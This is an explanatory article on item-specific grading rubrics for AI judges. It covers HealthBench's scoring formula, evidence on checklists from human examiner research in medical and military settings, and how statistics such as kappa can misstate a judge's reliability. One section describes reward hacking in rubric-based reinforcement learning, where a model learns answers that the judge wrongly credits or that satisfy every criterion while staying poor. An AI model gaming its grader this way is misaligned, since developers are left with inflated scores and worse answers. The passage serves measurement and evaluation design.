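# Item-specific grading rubrics for AI judges: reliability and exploitability

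## What is an item-specific rubric, and how does an AI judge use one?

An item-specific rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers to one question. The idea comes from education, where examiners have long used rubrics to mark essays and practical work. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have adopted it because many tasks they care about have no single correct answer that a program could check. For example, a reply to a medical question can be accurate but still be incomplete or impossible for a layperson to follow.

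The grader is usually another language model, called an AI judge, that reads a question and an answer and returns a grade. Papers also call it a verifier or an autorater. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the rubric, which sets the standard, from the judge, which applies it. A developer can also ask a judge for a mark out of ten without giving it a rubric, but then the standard stays inside the model, where nobody can read or correct it.

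### Choices in writing a rubric

Suppose a user who weighs 50 kg asks how much to take of a drug dosed at 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. A generic rubric, which applies the same criteria to every item of a kind, might include the criterion "includes all relevant clinical facts". The judge then has to work out which facts are relevant and whether the answer states them correctly, so the grade depends heavily on the judge's medical knowledge. An item-specific rubric could instead include the criterion "states that a single dose is 500 mg", and the judge would only have to look for that number. This example is invented, but *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) gives its rubric-writing model a similar pattern, "Correctly identifies the recommended dosage of 500 mg", worth 8 points.

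The judge now relies on the rubric's writer for the medical knowledge. If the writer got the calculation wrong, the judge will mark correct answers down. Vague criteria cause a different problem. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) found that judges often marked coarse criteria as met for both good and bad answers, which left many ties.

Item-specific criteria take a long time to write and can't be reused for other questions. For *ClinConsensus*, a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese clinical cases with 30 criteria each, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report that writing a case with its rubric took a physician roughly 8 to 16 hours. Some groups therefore use generic criteria and tailor only the selection. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) reduced a large set of item-specific criteria to 29 reusable ones, and a model picks those that suit each new prompt. Google Research starts with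 a long list of yes/no questions and has its Gemini model drop the ones that are irrelevant to the answer being graded.

A rubric's author also decides how many judgments the judge makes. A holistic score is a single overall grade. An analytic rubric has the judge score each criterion separately. In the extreme case, which Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call "atomic" in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, every criterion is one yes/no proposition. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, sends each criterion to the judge in a separate request by default to guard against the halo effect, in which a good impression on one quality raises the marks for others. Separate verdicts also show the developer which criteria an answer failed. A compromise is to give the judge the whole rubric at once and ask for one number, which takes less compute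 but doesn't show how much each criterion contributed.

The last choice is between a yes/no checklist and a scale of levels. Educators often reserve "rubric" for a scale with written descriptions of weak, middling and strong work on each criterion, but most AI research uses the word for checklists too. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains models on simulated patients, uses a numbered scale: a consultation that ends too early gets a 1 on every criterion, while a model that asks for information the patient refuses to give gets a 4 or 5. Levels can record partial success, but the judge then has to choose the right level for each answer. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared a Gemini judge with reference labels for 100 chatbot conversations, the judge matched the label 87% of the time on the one yes/no criterion and 38–58% of the time on four criteria with ordered levels. On those four, it was within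 one level of the label 85–93% of the time. Some of the gap in exact matches arises because a yes/no question has fewer wrong answers to choose from.

### HealthBench

The best-known item-specific rubrics belong to HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Zheng and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Language models generated most of the conversations. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, never zero, and a response that meets a negative criterion loses points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two criteria. A response earns 7 points if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and loses 8 if it "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose."

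HealthBench combines item-specific criteria with shared ones. In the 3,474 questions whose rubrics Agnoli and colleagues used, about 85% of the criteria applied to only one conversation. The rest came from a pool of 34 consensus criteria that recur across conversations. About 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. According to the documentation of Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the benchmark in a UK government collection of evaluation code, 39% of all criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy, and the rest concern awareness of context, communication and following instructions.

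The judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each criterion, it receives the conversation, the answer and only that criterion, and it returns "met" or "not met", so grading one model on the full benchmark takes nearly 49,000 requests.

OpenAI compared the judge's verdicts with physicians', and Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on a sample of 3,000 graded examples. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681 on macro-F1, an agreement measure that runs from 0 to 1). But the physicians graded only the 34 shared criteria, so the comparison offers no direct evidence about the item-specific criteria, which are the majority.

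The choice of judge can also change the result. Inspect Evals uses the smaller GPT-4o mini by default. On the full set of conversations, its run gave GPT-4o a score of 0.32, the same as OpenAI's published figure, but gave the older GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.22, compared with OpenAI's 0.16. The run also used newly generated answers, so the judge may not explain the whole difference. Still, a HealthBench score is hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

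### From verdicts to a score

Let wⱼ be the points attached to criterion j, and let zⱼ be 1 if the judge marks it met and 0 if not. HealthBench's score for one answer is

score = (sum of wⱼ × zⱼ over all criteria) ÷ (sum of wⱼ over the positive criteria only)

The numerator is the total points the answer earned, minus any penalties. The denominator is the most points any answer could earn. Here is an invented rubric for the 50 kg user, applied to an answer that gives the right dose, omits the time to leave between doses, and warns against doubling up.

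| Criterion | Points | Correct verdict | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that a single dose is 500 mg | +8 | met | 8 |
| Says to wait at least six hours between doses | +5 | not met | 0 |
| Advises asking a pharmacist before adding other medicines | +3 | met | 3 |
| Recommends a double dose after a missed one | −8 | not met | 0 |

The positive points total 16, so the score is 11 ÷ 16, or 0.69. If the judge overlooks the "do not" before "double dose" in the answer's warning and marks the last criterion as met, the score drops to (11 − 8) ÷ 16, or 0.19. If the judge instead marks that criterion correctly but credits the six-hour gap, which the answer never mentions, the score rises to 1.0. Crediting the gap is a false positive, meaning a criterion is marked as met when it is not.

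One wrong verdict generally changes the score by the absolute value of that criterion's points divided by the total positive points. Here that is 0.50 for either 8-point criterion and 0.19 for the 3-point one. One error has less effect in a longer rubric. With eleven equally weighted positive criteria, it changes the score by 0.09.

Versions of the formula differ in how they treat bad answers. An answer that recommends the double dose and does nothing else scores −8 ÷ 16 = −0.5. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), HealthBench keeps such negative scores and then averages over conversations, weighting each equally regardless of how many criteria it has. Rao and Callison-Burch instead raise any negative score to zero immediately, so the dangerous answer scores the same as an empty one. For a rubric with only penalties, where the HealthBench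 formula would divide by zero, they start at 1 and subtract the penalties.

*The Rules of the Game* divides an answer's points by the sum of all the weights, which is fine when every weight is positive. But the rubric above has a negative weight, so the divisor would be 8 + 5 + 3 − 8 = 8, and the answer would score 1.375 on a scale that should stop at 1.

### Two uses of the score

In the older use, a developer averages the scores over many items to compare different models or successive versions of one model. Agnoli and colleagues graded the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results this way and found that the summaries earned 38.2% of the available points.

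The newer use of rubrics is to compute the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a numerical reward determines which of a model's attempts become more likely. In a typical round, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and an AI judge grades each one against the prompt's rubric. The training algorithm then compares the scores and adjusts the model to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) computes the reward as the weighted share of criteria met, so that rewards are comparable between a prompt with five criteria and one with twenty.

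This shift took about three years. Chen and colleagues describe the rubrics of 2023 as evaluation tools that broke a general impression of quality into named dimensions. During 2023 and 2024, rubrics also increasingly guided model alignment. HealthBench then supplied expert criteria for individual questions on a large scale. In July 2025, *Rubrics as Rewards* still called item-specific rubrics an underexplored training signal, and reported gains of up to 31% on HealthBench over training on a single overall rating. Chen and colleagues date the general use of rubrics as rewards to 2025–2026. By August 2026, *ResidencyRL* had a custom rubric for each of 299 simulated patients.

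A judging error matters more when training a model than when comparing models. A judge that is equally lenient towards every model inflates all their scores but leaves the ranking roughly unchanged. In training, the model's answers change in response to the judge's scores. If a false positive gives the incomplete answer above a 1.0, training will reinforce that answer more strongly than one that deserves a 0.9, each time the error occurs.

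### Reliability, validity and reward hacking

Reliability is how much scores stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the judge, the wording of its instructions, the occasion or the sample of items. Researchers express it with agreement coefficients. Validity is how well scores reflect the quality they are meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos heavy is reliable but not valid.

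AI judges can behave like that scale. One criterion in Rao and Callison-Burch's test asked whether a reply was the right length. The judge caught 70% of the replies that the reference labels marked as too short, but only 14% of those marked as too long. It was also lenient overall. Because both errors lean in one direction, a second run of the same judge would probably repeat most of them, and the two runs would agree with each other.

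Validity can also fail when every verdict is correct. Suppose the answer about the 50 kg user's drug meets all three positive criteria, avoids the penalty, and adds that the drug is safe with any amount of alcohol. If that claim is false, the answer is dangerous, but it still scores 1.0 because the rubric's author did not foresee the mistake and included no criterion about alcohol.

Averaging can hide a failure even when the rubric's author foresaw it. Zheng and colleagues point out that an answer can collect scattered points while leaving out a key safety check. They therefore give no credit unless an answer meets at least 10 of its 30 criteria. This helps against answers that meet few criteria, but all 30 count equally, so an answer can still reach ten without the safety check.

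The figure of ten comes from answers that physicians wrote to 285 of the cases. Other physicians graded these answers, which met 34% of the criteria on average. The eleven language models in the study scored between 40% and 52% on the full benchmark, but an AI judge graded them, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. The models may write better answers. It seems at least as likely that the rubrics reward spelling out points that a busy doctor leaves unsaid, in which case the score partly measures how thorough the written answer is.

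Reward hacking occurs when training raises a model's score but the quality of its answers does not improve. The model need not intend this, since the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. With a rubric, it can happen in two ways. The model can learn to give answers that the judge wrongly credits, or answers that meet every criterion but are poor in ways the rubric does not cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the first by taking the criteria that a model newly gains credit for during training and using a panel of reference judges to check what share of that credit is false. This kind of check cannot detect the second, because the panel uses the same rubric.

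## Did tailoring rubrics to the task make human examiners more reliable?

In the few studies that tested this directly, examiners who used criteria written for the task agreed with one another less often, or ranked candidates less consistently, than examiners who used broad criteria. But the studies are small, and most changed something else along with the rubric. Most also come from medical education, where people have argued over task-specific checklists since the 1990s.

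### What the reviews found

Much of the research on rubrics in education addresses the easier question of whether a rubric helps at all. In a review, Jonsson and Svingby (2007) found that rubrics could make scoring more reliable but did not by themselves make it valid. In *A review of rubric use in higher education*, Reddy and Andrade (2010) similarly found that studies of rater reliability tended to show that rubrics help examiners interpret students' work fairly similarly, but they wanted more rigorous methods and more attention to validity.

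In principle, tailoring should help untrained examiners most, because they don't have to decide what counts as relevant. But someone has to write the rubric, and HEQCO (2020), the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario, notes that instructors without training in rubric development can find it hard to capture the criteria they mean to measure. It refers them to 16 generic rubrics from the Association of American Colleges & Universities, which it describes as a gold standard.

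A 2018 review of 46 studies of rubrics in higher education, covering 51 rubrics, found no relation between the type of rubric and the studies' results. But only three of the 51 were task-specific rubrics that described the work expected, so the review could hardly have detected an effect of tailoring. Every study also reported positive outcomes, so there was almost no variation in results for the type of rubric to explain. Task-specific rubrics are rare in this literature partly because teachers like to hand out the rubric with the assignment, and a task-specific one would give away the answers.

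### Generic against task-specific rubrics

The closest thing to a direct test comes from medical students' research projects, each marked by two examiners. In *Assessing a Capstone Research Project in Medical Training*, Reid, Chiavaroli and Bilszta (2022) compared two years of marking under one generic rubric with the next two years, when examiners used task-specific rubrics. Based on examiners' feedback and earlier literature, they expected the new rubrics to bring marks closer together, so that fewer projects would need arbitration. The opposite happened. Under the generic rubric, 10.2% of projects went to arbitration in the first year and 8.4% in the second, compared with 35.5% and 24.8% under the task-specific rubrics (Yeo, Signorelli and colleagues, 2024, *A Retrospective Cohort Analysis Comparing Analytic and Holistic Marking Rubrics*).

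The arbitration rate roughly tripled under the task-specific rubrics, an increase too large to put down to chance, but it is less clear that tailoring caused it. The rubrics were new, and the rate fell from 35.5% to 24.8% in the second year, as one would expect if examiners were still learning to use them. Even then, it was about three times the rate under the generic rubric. The new rubrics may also have spread the marks over a wider range, which would send more projects to arbitration even if examiners ranked them just as consistently. And "task-specific" probably means something looser here than it does in HealthBench. Students presumably investigated different questions, so a shared rubric could not have listed the facts that each report should contain.

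*Abdominal ultrasound performance assessment* (Schneider, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) compared two scales on the same performances, which avoided the problem of comparing different years. Two assessors watched each performance as 80 medical students in Bern did short practical ultrasound tasks. One assessor used a generic scale, and the other used an extended scale with precise instructions for that task. Both scales covered the same five areas, such as handling the transducer and explaining the image, and added up to 30 points.

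The generic scale was more reliable than the extended scale on both of the study's measures. Its internal consistency, meaning how well the five ratings of a performance agreed with one another, was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the extended scale. Schneider and colleagues point out that an assessor who habitually gives the same number in all five areas also raises this figure. They therefore calculated a second coefficient, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between students. The gap was smaller on this measure, with 0.53 for the generic scale and 0.47 for the extended one. They project that an exam would need 10 stations with the generic scale, or 13 with the extended one, to reach the reliability usually expected for pass/fail decisions.

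With only 80 students in the sample, I would not put much weight on the gap between 0.53 and 0.47. The study also can't show whether two assessors using the same scale would agree, because only one assessor used each scale at a station. Still, I see no sign that the extra detail helped, even though 23 of the 25 assessors were student tutors rather than physicians and might be expected to need it.

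In their own study, Yeo and colleagues compared a single holistic grade with separate grades for each criterion; they did not test whether tailoring the rubric to the task helped. At the University of New South Wales, pairs of examiners marked medical students' research manuscripts holistically from 2016 to 2018 and with an analytic rubric from 2019 to 2021. The average gap between the two examiners' marks fell from 6.6 to 3.5, and the share of manuscripts that needed a third examiner fell from 18.7% to 6.8%.

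This evidence for analytic rubrics looks weaker when the results are read year by year. The average gap was 8.0, 6.2 and 5.6 in the three holistic years, then 5.0, 3.5 and 3.3 in the analytic ones. The gap was already shrinking before the rubric changed, and the change made no visible break in the trend. In 2019, the first year of the analytic rubric, 17% of manuscripts needed a third examiner, compared with 20% the year before. The analytic rubric may well have helped, but the examiners seem to have been converging anyway.

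### Checklists in clinical examinations

The largest body of evidence concerns the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Candidates move around a circuit of timed stations and do a different task at each, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient or stitching a wound. At many of these exams, the examiner uses a checklist to mark which actions the candidate performs. *A review of instruments for assessing complex vocational competence*, an article from the exam organization Cambridge Assessment, notes that every task requires its own checklist. These checklists are therefore item-specific rubrics, much like those that AI judges use.

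The alternative is a global rating, in which the examiner uses a scale to give either one overall grade for the station or a few grades for broad qualities such as efficiency. In *#KeyLIMEPodcast 86*, a discussion for medical educators, Sherbino describes the choice as one between standardization, which improves reliability but can reduce a performance to its superficial features, and experts' overall judgment, which lets in their biases. The two formats differ in more than tailoring, though. With a checklist, the examiner makes many yes/no decisions about one task, while a global rating involves a few graded decisions that often apply to any task. When one format does better, it is hard to tell which difference is responsible.

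Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996), in *The risks of thoroughness*, ran an eight-station OSCE for 96 medical students. Examiners graded 39 of them with detailed checklists and 57 with a single global rating per station. The examiners who gave global ratings had not filled in a checklist first, so it could not have influenced them. The two formats were equally reliable, both between raters and between stations, so the great deal of work put into the checklists apparently did not make grading more consistent. Both formats also correlated about equally well with a multiple-choice test.

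Regehr and colleagues (1998) found task-specific checklists slightly less reliable than global ratings. They tested 53 surgery residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) at eight stations, each with a simulated operation. At each station, one surgeon completed a checklist and then a global rating, and a second surgeon gave only a global rating. Inter-station reliability, which measures how consistently the residents ranked from one station to the next, was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.89 for the global ratings that followed a checklist, and 0.85 for the global ratings given alone. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, the checklists would have needed about 12 stations instead of eight to reach 0.85.

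Part of this gap may have little to do with how consistently the surgeons marked. A global scale covers similar qualities at every station, while each checklist lists the steps of a different operation, so global scores should correlate more between stations even if the surgeons apply both instruments equally well. But Regehr and colleagues also looked at validity, and found that checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variance in the residents' level of training. Adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%, so the surgeons had evidently noticed something in the more advanced residents that the checklists didn't cover.

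### Why a checklist can penalize experts

The most damaging result for checklists came from *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999), in which experienced physicians scored lower than trainees on two psychiatry stations.

The usual explanation is that checklists reward thoroughness. Suppose a station presents a patient with chest pain, and the checklist has 20 questions that a doctor might ask. A student who doesn't yet know which questions matter asks 16 and scores 80%. A cardiologist forms a suspicion after the third answer, asks five more questions to confirm it, and makes the right diagnosis but scores 40%. The examiner has marked both checklists correctly, but the number of questions asked indicates skill among beginners and not among experts. Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014) likewise write in *Assessing the Assessment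 in Emergency Care Training* that checklists mimic a novice's approach to a problem.

A checklist can also miss differences in how well someone does each step. In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine*, Read, Bell and colleagues (2015) describe one student who performs a procedure quickly and another who repeats the steps until each goes right, both of whom can earn the same ticks.

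### Why examiners disagreed about yes/no items

Checklists should still produce agreement, since a yes/no question about a visible action seems to leave little room for opinion. Dankbaar and colleagues tested this on Dutch doctors at the end of an emergency care course. Eight raters watched videos of 22 doctors treating a simulated patient and scored them using a checklist of critical decisions for that case, such as recognizing a blocked airway, and broader scales for clinical competence, communication and overall performance.

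The raters' agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.30 on whether the decisions were correct and 0.39 on whether they were timely. It was 0.49 on the clinical scale and 0.50 on the overall rating. When the researchers asked about this, the raters gave different views on which checklist items were relevant. They came from emergency medicine, surgery, intensive care and anesthesiology, and Dankbaar and colleagues think a detailed list created more opportunities for these professional differences to affect the ratings.

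The authors conclude that global scales should replace checklists, which seems stronger than the data allow. Live examiners had given the doctors in the videos 93% on the checklist. When nearly everyone does nearly everything right, performances differ little, and this kind of agreement coefficient will be low even if raters make few errors. The lowest agreement, 0.27, was on the communication scale, which was not a checklist, so broad criteria don't guarantee consistency either.

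The veterinary study is more informative because every rater graded every student. Read and colleagues had 12 raters score videos of 12 students at four stations, including putting a halter on a cow and suturing skin. Six of the raters had graded OSCEs before and six had not. The reliability of checklist scores was 0.76 for the experienced raters and 0.42 for the novices. Global ratings were more reliable in both groups, at 0.86 for the experienced raters and 0.70 for the novices.

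The global scales in this study were tailored to the task, as the checklists were. The researchers built one for each station by grouping its checklist items into six to eight broader dimensions and adding qualities such as economy of motion. The main difference was that the checklists had 8 to 40 yes/no items, while the global scales had a handful of graded ones. This suggests that reliability may suffer from splitting a performance into small yes/no items rather than from tailoring. The evidence is imperfect because the raters always completed the checklist first and could have used it to prepare their global rating.

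The novices did worst with the checklist, even though it appears to require the least judgment of the formats. This also suggests that a tailored list does not make up for a lack of training.

### The defense of checklists

Later work has been more favorable to checklists. In 2015, Ilgen and colleagues reviewed 45 studies that measured the same thing with both a checklist and a global scale. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020) report in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* that the review concluded the evidence for checklists was not as weak as people had thought.

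Wood and Pugh (2019) re-examined the claim that checklists can't detect expertise, which they noted rested mainly on the two psychiatry stations. They analyzed 27 stations from three exams taken by internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Only one station showed the pattern Hodges and colleagues had reported, in which ratings rose with training but checklist scores did not. Both rose equally at 13 stations, and the other 13 fit neither pattern.

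This suggests that the original finding applies to particular stations rather than to checklists in general. Psychiatric interviews may be unusually poorly suited to checklists. But Wood and Pugh studied only residents, while Hodges and colleagues found the reversal between trainees and experienced physicians. A fourth-year resident may still work through a case step by step where a doctor with twenty years of practice would not. I think Wood and Pugh's study shows that checklists can track progress during training, but leaves open whether they can do so afterward.

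Homer and colleagues argue that much of the criticism is aimed at an outdated kind of checklist, a long list of isolated actions for examiners to tick off. At the medical school in Leeds, a station now typically has 13 items. Some cover only the essential features of the task, some combine several small actions into one judgment with three levels, and the more important ones carry more points. This kind of list rewards thoroughness less, because unnecessary questions earn nothing.

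To see whether the points mattered, Homer and colleagues rescored a final-year exam with 250 to 270 candidates using simple, nearly equal weights. The outcome changed for eight candidates. That is 3% of the group, but about 30% of those near the pass mark, assuming, as they do, that a tenth of the group was near it. Weights can therefore decide individual results even when they have little effect on the average. The original scores were also slightly more reliable than the new ones and matched the examiners' overall grades better.

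### Raters matter less than tasks

All these studies concern how to get more consistent marks for a given performance, but research on practical tests in schools and the military suggests that this is often the smaller problem. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) uses generalizability theory, which splits the variance in scores among sources such as raters and tasks, to analyze five data sets. Three came from schoolchildren doing practical work in science or mathematics, and two from a study of job performance that the US Congress had ordered.

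The military tests used something very close to an item-specific rubric. Marine Corps riflemen did 35 tasks, such as setting up a landing zone for helicopters or giving CPR. Each task had between 1 and 36 steps, and two retired noncommissioned officers marked every step right or wrong. Navy machinist's mates did 11 tasks in a ship's engine room and were scored the same way.

In all five data sets, differences between raters contributed almost nothing to the error. By far the largest source of error was the interaction between person and task. People who did well on one task did badly on another, and it was hard to predict which tasks a person would do well on.

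| Test | People tested | Share of score variance from person–task interaction | Tasks needed for a reliability of about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 50 | 82% | 23 |
| School mathematics | 105 | 49% | 15 |
| California science assessment | 120 | 48% | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 26 | 60% | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 150 | 55% | 35 |

The last column assumes one rater per task. Shavelson and colleagues conclude that one well-trained rater may be enough, but that a reliable score takes a large number of tasks. On these figures, money for a second rater would probably be better spent on more tasks. Choosing more similar tasks did not solve the problem. In one experiment, children used batteries and bulbs to work out what was inside six sealed boxes, and a child's success still varied considerably from box to box. Performance on a given task was also unstable over time. When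 26 pupils repeated two science tasks after five months, 59% of the variance came from pupils who did better on one task in May and on the other in October.

Read and colleagues' data support the same conclusion, although less strongly. For novice raters with checklists, their projected reliability is 0.35 with two raters at each of four stations and 0.44 with one rater at each of eight, though both plans need eight gradings per student. For experienced raters with checklists, the projected reliabilities of the two plans were about equal.

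The choice of examiner hardly affected the Marines' scores, but raters in the Dutch emergency course disagreed badly, even though both groups were marking lists of steps. The most likely reason is that the Marine examiners had all spent their careers with the same drills, while the Dutch raters came from different specialties and did not accept the same list. The format seems to matter less, since raters in the school mathematics test used a single six-point holistic scale, with no separate criteria, and agreed as well as the Marine examiners did.

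The freedom that a task gives the candidate probably matters too. *Item level examiner agreement*, a Cambridge Assessment study, compared examiners' agreement on whole exam scripts with the time candidates had for each mark, a rough guide to how long and open the answers were. Across four question papers, with one exception left out, agreement fell as the time per mark rose (a correlation of −0.99). Four papers are very few, but one would expect examiners to agree more about short, constrained answers than about essays, where a marking scheme can improve agreement only to a limited extent.

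Scores on task-specific checklists also depend on how demanding the list is, so a candidate with 60% on one checklist may have done better than a candidate with 80% on another. In the Dutch course, doctors met 92% to 96% of the checklist on three cases and only 40% on the fourth, while their global ratings did not differ significantly between cases. In the veterinary study, differences between stations made up 42% of the variance in experienced raters' checklist scores but only 10% of the variance in their global ratings.

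### What carries over to AI judges

The finding that performance varies from task to task should carry over to AI judging, because it concerns the candidates and not the graders. Even a perfect judge wouldn't remove that variation. A developer who compares two models on 30 prompts, with ten judges for each answer, will probably learn less than one who uses a single judge on 300 prompts. HealthBench's overall average should be fairly reliable despite this variation because it covers 5,000 conversations, but a score for one narrow topic rests on far fewer. The figures for children and Marines don't show how much language models vary from task to task, so that has to be measured separately.

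Checklists for AI judges also vary in difficulty, but this does less harm. Two models that answer the same questions are graded with the same rubrics, so a harsh rubric lowers both scores. The same is true in training when the algorithm compares several answers to one prompt. Uneven difficulty becomes a problem when someone compares scores across different sets of questions, or treats a score such as 60% as a fixed standard of quality.

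The bias towards thoroughness may well be worse with AI. A doctor at an OSCE station has a few minutes and has to choose what to ask, while a language model can easily mention every possible cause, test and warning in one answer. The physicians whose answers scored low on ClinConsensus look rather like the experienced doctors in Hodges and colleagues' exam. Better judging won't remove this bias, since it arises even when every tick is correct. People writing AI rubrics can also use the remedy Homer and colleagues suggest for medical schools, a short list of essential points with sensible weights.

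Other parts of the human record depend on limits that AI judges don't share. An OSCE examiner usually sees a performance once, live, and may have to watch for dozens of actions while filling in a form. Homer and colleagues cite this mental load as a reason to group small items together. An AI judge has the whole answer as text and can grade one criterion at a time, as GPT-4.1 does on HealthBench. It also doesn't get tired or slowly change its standards over weeks of marking, as people do. To the extent that long checklists failed because examiners couldn't keep up, we can infer little about AI judges from that failure.

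Human examiners apply a generic rubric hundreds of times and can discuss hard cases until they agree on how to interpret it. They partly have to start over with each new task-specific rubric, which may be why arbitration tripled in Reid and colleagues' study and then began to fall. An AI judge normally keeps no memory from one answer to the next, so it gains nothing from repetition unless the developer adds worked examples to its instructions or trains it further. I therefore suspect that the human studies overstate the advantage of generic rubrics for AI judges.

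AI judges probably share some of the human examiners' disagreement about what a criterion is for. The Dutch raters diverged because each had a professional opinion about which items were relevant. AI models are trained differently, and could differ in how literally they read a criterion or how much they require before marking it as met. Running one model several times would not reveal these differences. The risk of disagreement should be smallest for criteria that resemble the Marines' steps, such as "states that a single dose is 500 mg", and larger for criteria such as "explains the risks clearly", even when written for a single question.

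## How is a judge's reliability measured, and which statistics mislead?

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of verdicts on which an AI judge matches a human grader. It overstates the judge's reliability when most verdicts are the same. Suppose a judge and a human each grade the same 100 criteria, each marks 90 as met, and they agree on 88. Percent agreement is 88%, but the judge agrees with the human on only 4 of the 10 criteria the human marked as unmet.

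| | Human: met | Human: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 84 | 6 |
| Judge: not met | 6 | 4 |

Agreement of 88% is only six percentage points above chance here. A judge that marked a random 90 of the 100 criteria as met would agree with this human 82% of the time on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and a judge that marked everything as met would agree 90% of the time.

### Correcting for chance

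Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each mark 90 of 100 criteria as met and agree on 88. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each grader had marked only 50 criteria as met, the same 88 agreements would give a kappa of 0.76.

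Kappa compares two graders. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, even when some verdicts are missing, and can count small differences on an ordered scale as less disagreement than large ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the 100 verdicts above, alpha is 0.34, almost the same as kappa.

A low alpha can mean that judges rank the answers differently, or only that some judges are stricter. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, therefore reports alpha next to a rank correlation, which ignores strictness. The two figures were nearly identical for its three AI judges, so the judges disagreed about which answers were better.

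### When a low kappa is misleading

Kappa can also be low when graders usually agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, ratings of one quality matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. Nearly all the ratings fell in one category, so the agreement expected by chance was about as high as the observed agreement.

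The same effect makes it hard to compare kappas between datasets. A judge that correctly grades 95% of met criteria and 95% of unmet criteria has a kappa of 0.90 when answers meet half the criteria, but 0.76 when they meet 90% of them. A developer who tracks kappa while the graded model improves could therefore conclude that the judge is getting worse even though it hasn't changed.

Papers differ in how they report agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa because safety labels are often lopsided. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares each judge's kappa with the average human's, 0.801, which is a fairer baseline if the humans graded the same answers. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) replaces kappa with raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK fixes chance agreement at one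 half for yes/no verdicts, while AC1 assumes less chance agreement as the verdicts become more one-sided.

For the 100 verdicts above, PABAK is 0.76 and AC1 is 0.85, so a developer could truthfully report 0.33, 0.76 or 0.85 for the same judge. The coefficients can also move in opposite directions. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four AI systems looked for debt covenants in company filings. After a change to the rule about which documents counted, kappa rose slightly and AC1 fell slightly for all six pairs of systems.

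A judge's kappa can fall far below its match rate for reasons other than chance agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges on pairs of answers. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions with human preferences, the judge with the highest kappa matched the human choice 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Most of this gap probably comes from ties, because the match rate leaves out pairs that humans called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. The paper attributes such gaps to chance agreement, but chance would have to produce 69% agreement to explain this one, and three equally common labels (first answer, second answer, tie) produce about 33%. On RewardBench, where every pair has a preferred answer, the same judge had a match rate of 95.6% and a kappa of 0.90, which is close to what the correction for chance alone would give.

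### Separating the two kinds of error

All these coefficients combine false positives and false negatives, which a rubric's author would want to see separately. In the example, the judge credited six of the ten criteria that the human marked as not met, a false-positive rate of 60%. It missed six of the 90 that the human marked as met, a false-negative rate of 7%.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging the judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. In the example, that gives (0.93 + 0.40) ÷ 2, or 0.67. The paper's argument starts from the judge's usual purpose, which is to compare models. If a judge makes errors at the same rates on two models, the measured difference between them equals the true difference multiplied by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 0.93 − 0.60 = 0.33 here. If one model truly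 meets 30 percentage points more of the criteria than another, the measured gap will be about 10 points.

The choice of statistic can change which judge a developer picks. In one case, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a safety policy. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other responses, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B scored higher on both accuracy and macro-F1 because most responses were harmless. But A preserves more of the true difference in violation rates between models (61%, against 49% for B). OpenAI also used macro-F1 to compare GPT-4.1 with physicians on HealthBench, so those figures depend partly on how many criteria the sampled answers met.

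The two error rates are still imprecise when the sample is small. With only ten unmet criteria, an observed false-positive rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. To estimate how often a judge gives false credit, developers need many answers that fail.

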